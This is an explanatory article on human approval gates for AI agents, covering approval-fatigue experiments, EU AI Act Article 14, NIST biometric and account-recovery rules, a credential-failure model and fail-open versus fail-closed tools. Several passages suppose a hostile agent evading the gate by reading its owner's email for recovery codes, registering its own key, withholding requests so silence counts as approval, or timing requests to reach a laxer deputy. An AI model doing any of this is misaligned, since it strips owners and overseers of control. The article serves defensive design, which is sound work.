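Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

An automated approver is clearly better for someone who would otherwise click through the prompts or switch them off. Anthropic calls the 17% version "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

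The best arrangement might use both a person and software, but the result depends heavily on how they are combined. In Anthropic's experiment, the tester and the software both approved the dangerous command in 110 of 1,053 cases, and at least one of them approved it in 916. If an action needed approval from both, 10% of the dangerous commands would run. If the software passed everything it blocked to a person who could overrule it, 87% would run, slightly worse than relying on the person alone. Claude Code passes far fewer blocked actions to a person. People would probably be more careful if the prompt showed that the software had blocked the action, but the testers never saw such a warning.

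### Asking less often, or about something else

Another way to reduce fatigue, proposed by Huang and Zhou, is to prompt people only for the most serious actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* supports this with a simulation in which oversight improves and then worsens as the reviewer's load grows, but it notes that the result still needs testing with people. In Yan's experiment, which offers a small test, one group received prompts for only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven unrequested ones. That group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% for people who had to decide on all 18, so fewer prompts didn't make them more careful. However, the session took only about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for much fatigue.

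A user could also approve a plan instead of each step. She makes fewer decisions this way, and a plan can reveal a harmful combination of steps that each look harmless alone. But approving a plan gives the agent standing permission for everything it later does under that plan. Software would still have to check each step against the plan, which would be hard if the plan were as vague as "tidy up the database".

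Permissions could also expire. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. A permission that ends after an hour, or after five uses, limits the harm from a tired decision. EU payment law similarly requires a full check after five small payments in a row. But expiry brings back some of the prompts, and users might renew permissions as automatically as they granted them.

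Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, doubt that approval makes as much difference as it seems to. They rank agents by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch and press an emergency stop. The approver is one level below the observer, and the agent consults them only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. They argue that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs only a simple approval to do so pose similar risks, even though a safety test might rate the first as dangerous and the second as safer.

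The experiments partly support them. If Anthropic's testers answered the prompts, a gate would still let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which is close to having no gate. But Hossain and colleagues' volunteers stopped three quarters of harmful requests when the prompt gave them enough information. The argument therefore applies to approvals that people give easily, and designers can make it harder to approve without thinking.

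### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

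These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. The oversight duties didn't change (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). An agent that maintains a shop's website would normally fall outside the high-risk rules.

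Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of harmful actions that an overseer has to catch. A company could therefore install an approval prompt, warn its staff about automation bias, and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. Testing reviewers with planted requests would give a regulator better evidence of whether they catch harmful actions than confirming that a prompt exists. Technical standards could specify such a test, but most of those for high-risk systems are unfinished.

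The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics, for example by matching a face in camera footage. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the second check adds almost nothing if both people confirm matches by habit.

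## What should happen when the usual approval is unavailable?

The shop owner may have lost her phone, burnt her finger or boarded a plane when her agent requests approval to delete a database. Without a fallback, she can't approve anything, but a weak fallback becomes the easiest way to get past the approval gate.

### Why a gate needs an alternative

NIST, the US standards agency, writes its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) mainly for government online services. The guidelines list many reasons a biometric check may reject the right person. The person's hands may be wet, dry, dirty or injured. People who handle chemicals or work a lot with their hands may have worn fingerprints, and some people are missing fingers. Masks, changes in weight and eye surgery can affect face or iris recognition.

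NIST recommends that a biometric system falsely reject the right person in fewer than 5% of attempts. If the rate were 5% and errors were independent, the chance of three false rejections in a row would be 1 in 8,000. But someone with worn fingerprints may be rejected nearly every time, even if the average rate is low.

No single alternative suits everyone. Texted codes don't reach rural areas without mobile service, people with poor sight may struggle to read a code on a small screen, and some people with disabilities find it hard to type a password accurately.

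A backup way to approve actions can also improve security, because a shop owner who has been locked out twice without one may turn off the approval requirement.

### What NIST requires

NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical device such as a phone, partly because they aren't secret. Anyone can photograph a face, and people leave fingerprints on the things they touch. The main rules are:

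- The service must always offer an alternative that doesn't use biometrics.
- The false accept rate must be 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups.
- After five failures in a row, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt.
- After 50 failures in a row, it must turn the biometric off and offer another method if the user already has one.

The last two limits double for systems that can detect fake fingers or faces well enough.

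The first rule seems to conflict with OWASP's view that a passcode fallback is a weakness for sensitive actions. A bank can satisfy both by offering a separate password as the alternative. NIST is more lenient, since it also lets the user enter the PIN that unlocks her phone, if she enters it again for the login.

NIST wants services to encourage users to keep at least two separate ways to log in, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. To add another, a user must log in at the security level the new one will provide, or at the highest level her account has. The service must then notify her through a separate channel.

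If she has nothing left that meets the required level, she has to recover the account. NIST recognises four general methods:

| Method | How it works | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | She keeps a long random code offline, for example on paper | None, but it works only once |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code to an address she registered earlier | 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous US |
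| Recovery contact | The service sends the code to someone she trusts, who passes it on | Up to 24 hours longer than for an issued code |
| Repeated identity check | She proves who she is again, as she did when she enrolled | None given |

For an account that normally requires two factors, the user needs either two codes obtained by different methods or one code and another credential that she still has, such as her password. If the service originally checked her identity, passing that check again is also enough.

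These rules guard against a human impostor better than against an AI agent. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, bans services from sending login codes by email, but the ban doesn't cover recovery codes. An agent that can read its owner's email and saved browser passwords may therefore have a recovery code and a credential, which is all the second option requires. A service that holds agents' actions for approval should not accept that combination.

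### Safe, lost, leaked or stolen

Mouallem and Eyal (2023), in *Asynchronous Authentication*, provide a way to compare such rules. In their model, an owner and an attacker both try to convince a service that they are the owner. Each credential is in one of four states:

| State | Does the owner have it? | Does the attacker have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
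| Stolen | No | Yes |

A *mechanism* is a procedure for deciding who the owner is. It succeeds if it accepts her and rejects the attacker, no matter what the attacker does or how long messages take to arrive.

Mouallem and Eyal prove that, under these conditions, the designer needs to consider only simple rules about which credentials a person must present. For any more elaborate procedure, some simple rule succeeds in all the same situations and perhaps more. With two credentials, the four useful rules are to require the first, require the second, accept either, or require both. None is best in every situation, so the choice depends on how often people lose credentials and how often credentials leak.

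Suppose that nobody steals credentials outright, and that each of the two has probability p of being lost and q of being leaked, independently of the other. The success rates are:

- *Either:* (1 − q)² − p². Neither credential may have leaked, and the owner must not have lost both.
- *Both:* (1 − p)² − q². The owner must not have lost either credential, and they must not both have leaked.

With a 5% chance of loss and a 0.1% chance of a leak, the results are:

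| Rule | Succeeds | Owner locked out | Attacker can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential alone | 94.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Either | 99.55% | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| Both | 90.25% | 9.75% | 0.0001% |

If the rates are swapped, so that leaks are common and losses rare, the success rates of "either" and "both" swap too. Daugman's error rates for combined tests follow the same pattern.

The success rate gives lockouts and break-ins equal weight. With the figures in the table, "both" becomes the better rule once a break-in is more than about 48 times as bad as a lockout. A break-in could easily be that much worse for a database holding years of customer records, but probably not for a website that the owner only wants to restart.

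A credential the agent can reach counts as certainly leaked. If an agent can read its owner's email, a gate that accepts either an emailed code or her phone has a success rate of zero. Not every agent would use the code, but the gate couldn't stop one that did. A gate that requires both succeeds 94.9% of the time, the same as one that requires only the phone. Requiring the emailed code as well adds no protection against that agent, and it would lock the owner out if she lost access to her email.

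### Using credentials that people easily lose or leak

Weak credentials can still be useful if the designer puts them in the right place. Mouallem and Eyal wrote a program that searches for nearly optimal rules, because the number of possible rules grows too fast to try them all. They assumed that an ordinary credential has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being leaked. With only two such credentials, even the best rule fails 2% of the time.

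Mouallem and Eyal then added credentials that the owner loses 30% of the time but that never leak, such as a hard password that she memorises without a backup. The best rule accepts any one of these, or more than half of the ordinary credentials. With two ordinary credentials, adding one easily lost credential cuts the failure rate to 0.6%, and adding two cuts it to 0.2%. Mouallem and Eyal report 0.6% for adding two, but under their rule that is the failure rate for adding one.

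Credentials that leak easily should be an additional requirement rather than a substitute for other credentials. Email providers used to let people reset a password by answering questions such as the name of their first pet, which made the answers a substitute for the password. The program found that a service should instead require all the answers plus at least half of the ordinary credentials. If answers leak 30% of the time and the owner never forgets them, adding two questions to two ordinary credentials reduces the failure rate from 2% to 0.2%.

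A recovery code that the shop owner keeps on paper in a locked drawer is an example of the easily lost type. She may not find it when she needs it, but her agent can't read it as long as it exists only on paper.

All these percentages are illustrative. Mouallem and Eyal know of no public statistics on how often people lose or leak credentials. They also assume that credentials fail independently, which is doubtful for several credentials on one computer. If an agent gains control of the computer, every password and code stored there leaks at once.

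### When the check can't run

A gate may also have no way to request approval, for example because the computer has no fingerprint sensor. It then either *fails open*, allowing the action, or *fails closed*, blocking it. Of two open-source tools that use Touch ID, one fails open and the other fails closed.

The tool guardrail blocks destructive commands from AI coding agents, but the user can override a block with Touch ID. In version 0.1.0, the override always fails on computers other than Macs and when no one is using the program interactively. It also fails if the Mac reports that it can't authenticate the user. In each case the command stays blocked.

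bwx-cli is an unofficial command-line program for the password manager Bitwarden. On a Mac, users can have it ask for a fingerprint before it signs a remote login or generates a one-time code, or before it releases any secret. On other systems, version 2.3.1 carries out the action without a prompt, because the function that should ask for the fingerprint always reports success. According to a comment in the code, this lets the rest of the program call the function without special handling for each system.

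The difference partly reflects what the tools are for. In guardrail, a fingerprint allows an exception to a block, so a missing sensor leaves the block in place. In bwx-cli, the fingerprint is an optional precaution that is off by default, and the user presumably still has to unlock her passwords another way. Going without the check may be acceptable for a person at her own Linux computer, but it would be a poor design for a gate on an AI agent, which could then obtain secrets from an unlocked store without anyone seeing a prompt. The program could instead report that the check is unavailable, as it already does on a Mac with its lid closed.

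Although guardrail is stricter than bwx-cli in failing closed, its prompt is more permissive. It accepts the Mac's login password as well as a fingerprint, whereas bwx-cli accepts only a biometric. After a successful override, guardrail reports a "biometric bypass" even if the user typed her password, so the message is not reliable evidence that she touched the sensor.

The guardrail developers also wrote an automated test that confirms the override fails when nobody is there to answer. Such tests are worth copying because a gate that fails open looks normal as long as its sensor works.

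An agent may be able to make the usual approval unavailable. In the model of Breckenridge and colleagues, a hostile agent can delay or drop any message between the owner and the service. If the gate treats an hour without a reply as approval, the agent can get approval by holding back the request. The same problem arises if the gate switches to an easier check whenever the usual one doesn't respond. For high-risk actions, the gate should therefore treat silence as a refusal, and it shouldn't offer a weaker check just because the stronger one has failed.

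### Ways to restore an approval

Failing closed is tolerable only if the owner can start approving actions again within a reasonable time. A designer can choose among at least five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who could misuse it | What the delay costs |
|---|---|---|
| A second device as strong as the first | Someone who takes the spare and can pass its check | Little, if the spare is nearby |
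| A waiting period with notice to the owner | Anyone who can start a request and keep the notice from her | Every action that can't wait until the period ends |
| A second person | That person, or someone who deceives them | Hours of lost work, or more at weekends |
| An emergency override with a log and a review | Anyone who may declare an emergency | Nothing beforehand, but a wrong action may do its harm before the review |
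| Re-enrolment in person | An impostor with convincing documents, or a dishonest clerk | Days of lost work, and the journey |

#### A second device

The shop owner can register a second phone while she still has the first. If each phone has the loss and leak rates used above, her chance of a successful approval rises from 94.9% to 99.55%, but the risk of a leak roughly doubles. She should keep the phones in different places so that a thief who takes her bag doesn't get both. A spare phone doesn't help if she is in hospital.

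Registering a spare authenticator needs as much protection as approving an action. NIST requires the user to log in at the same assurance level first and to receive a separate notice afterward. This would stop an agent from adding a spare that it controls, provided that both the login and the notice are outside the agent's reach.

#### A waiting period

With a waiting period, the service tells the owner that someone has asked to replace her phone, and makes the change only if she doesn't object in time. Apple uses a one-hour delay on stolen iPhones alongside biometric checks. But if the wait is the only protection, it has to be longer than the owner ever goes without seeing a notice. For example, a three-day wait wouldn't protect an owner who goes on holiday for two weeks without her phone.

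Mouallem and Eyal leave this arrangement out of their model because they assume a message may take any length of time to arrive. They point out that waiting for the real user to receive an email would be unacceptable for a small payment or an ordinary login. But replacing a lost phone is rare enough for a wait to be practical.

An agent that can delete emails could hide the notice of an account recovery from its owner. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses, and for accounts at its highest security level it requires a letter about any recovery. A letter is slow, but an agent can't delete it. The service also has to prevent the agent from cancelling recovery requests, since it could use this to keep its owner locked out indefinitely.

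#### A second person

Another person can help as a recovery contact or as a deputy. A recovery contact only passes on a code, which isn't enough by itself to take over the account under NIST's rules for two-factor accounts. A deputy can approve actions himself, which is more useful when the owner is on a plane but also lets him approve something the owner would have refused.

A deputy also gives the agent a second chance to get a harmful request approved. If the owner and the deputy each miss 20% of harmful requests independently, and the agent can ask both, at least one will approve 36% of those requests. To prevent this, the gate should treat a refusal by either person as final. The owner should also set the dates of her absence in advance, because a gate that forwards requests to the deputy after an hour without a reply lets the agent choose who answers by timing its request.

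The deputy can cause delays too. If he is asleep when a supplier payment is due, the shop may have to pay a late fee.

#### An emergency override

Some actions can't wait until the usual approval is available again. Suppose a hospital's drugs cabinet normally requires a nurse's fingerprint, and the sensor breaks during the night. A patient could suffer if the cabinet stayed shut, so the hospital might let the nurse open it with a PIN, record the time and the drug, and have a pharmacist review the entry the next morning.

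The review can deter misuse by staff who expect to be questioned, but it can't undo the harm. An override therefore suits actions that are urgent and either limited in scope or easy to reverse. The shop owner could allow one for restarting her website, but she would rarely have a good reason to delete a database in an emergency.

Deterrence may work poorly on an AI agent, which can't be fired or prosecuted. The owner should make sure the agent can't access the override or edit its log, and should track how often staff use the override. If they declare an emergency every week, the override has become an ordinary fallback, probably because the normal approval process is too slow or unreliable.

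#### Re-enrolment in person

An AI agent can't walk into a bank branch, so people can use a branch to recover their accounts as well as to approve actions. For anyone whose identity was verified at the strictest level, NIST requires that recovering the most secure accounts include a biometric comparison with a sample collected at the original supervised visit. This makes forged documents less useful, although a clerk could still collude with an impostor.

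An office visit may take days to arrange, and it excludes people who are too ill to travel or live too far away. Many online services have no offices. For those services, a waiting period combined with a printed recovery code may be the nearest substitute.

### What Countersign would need

Breckenridge and colleagues leave recovery unsolved in Countersign, their phone app for approvals. They say the owner of a lost phone would have to repeat something like the original enrolment. She would either restore an encrypted copy of her key kept by a trusted party, such as the service, or create a new key.

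Recovery therefore has to meet the same conditions as enrolment. Otherwise the agent could register its own key, no matter how well the old phone protected the previous one. Registering a second phone in advance avoids most of this problem, because the first phone can approve the second.

The shop could sensibly combine a spare phone at home with a printed recovery code that starts a one-week wait. Notice would go out by letter and to a phone the agent can't use. Deletions would wait for as long as necessary. The owner could allow an emergency restart of the website, since a mistaken restart would do little harm.

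### Testing the recovery

A tester can switch off the owner's phone, leave the agent's machine signed in, and try to recover the approval using only what is on that machine, including the inbox, saved passwords and synced files. If this works, the gate protects against the agent only as well as those items do, even if the phone passed every test.

The owner should then go through the real recovery process and time it. If it takes a week and she has to approve wages every Friday, she needs to set up another arrangement for wages in advance, in case she loses her phone.
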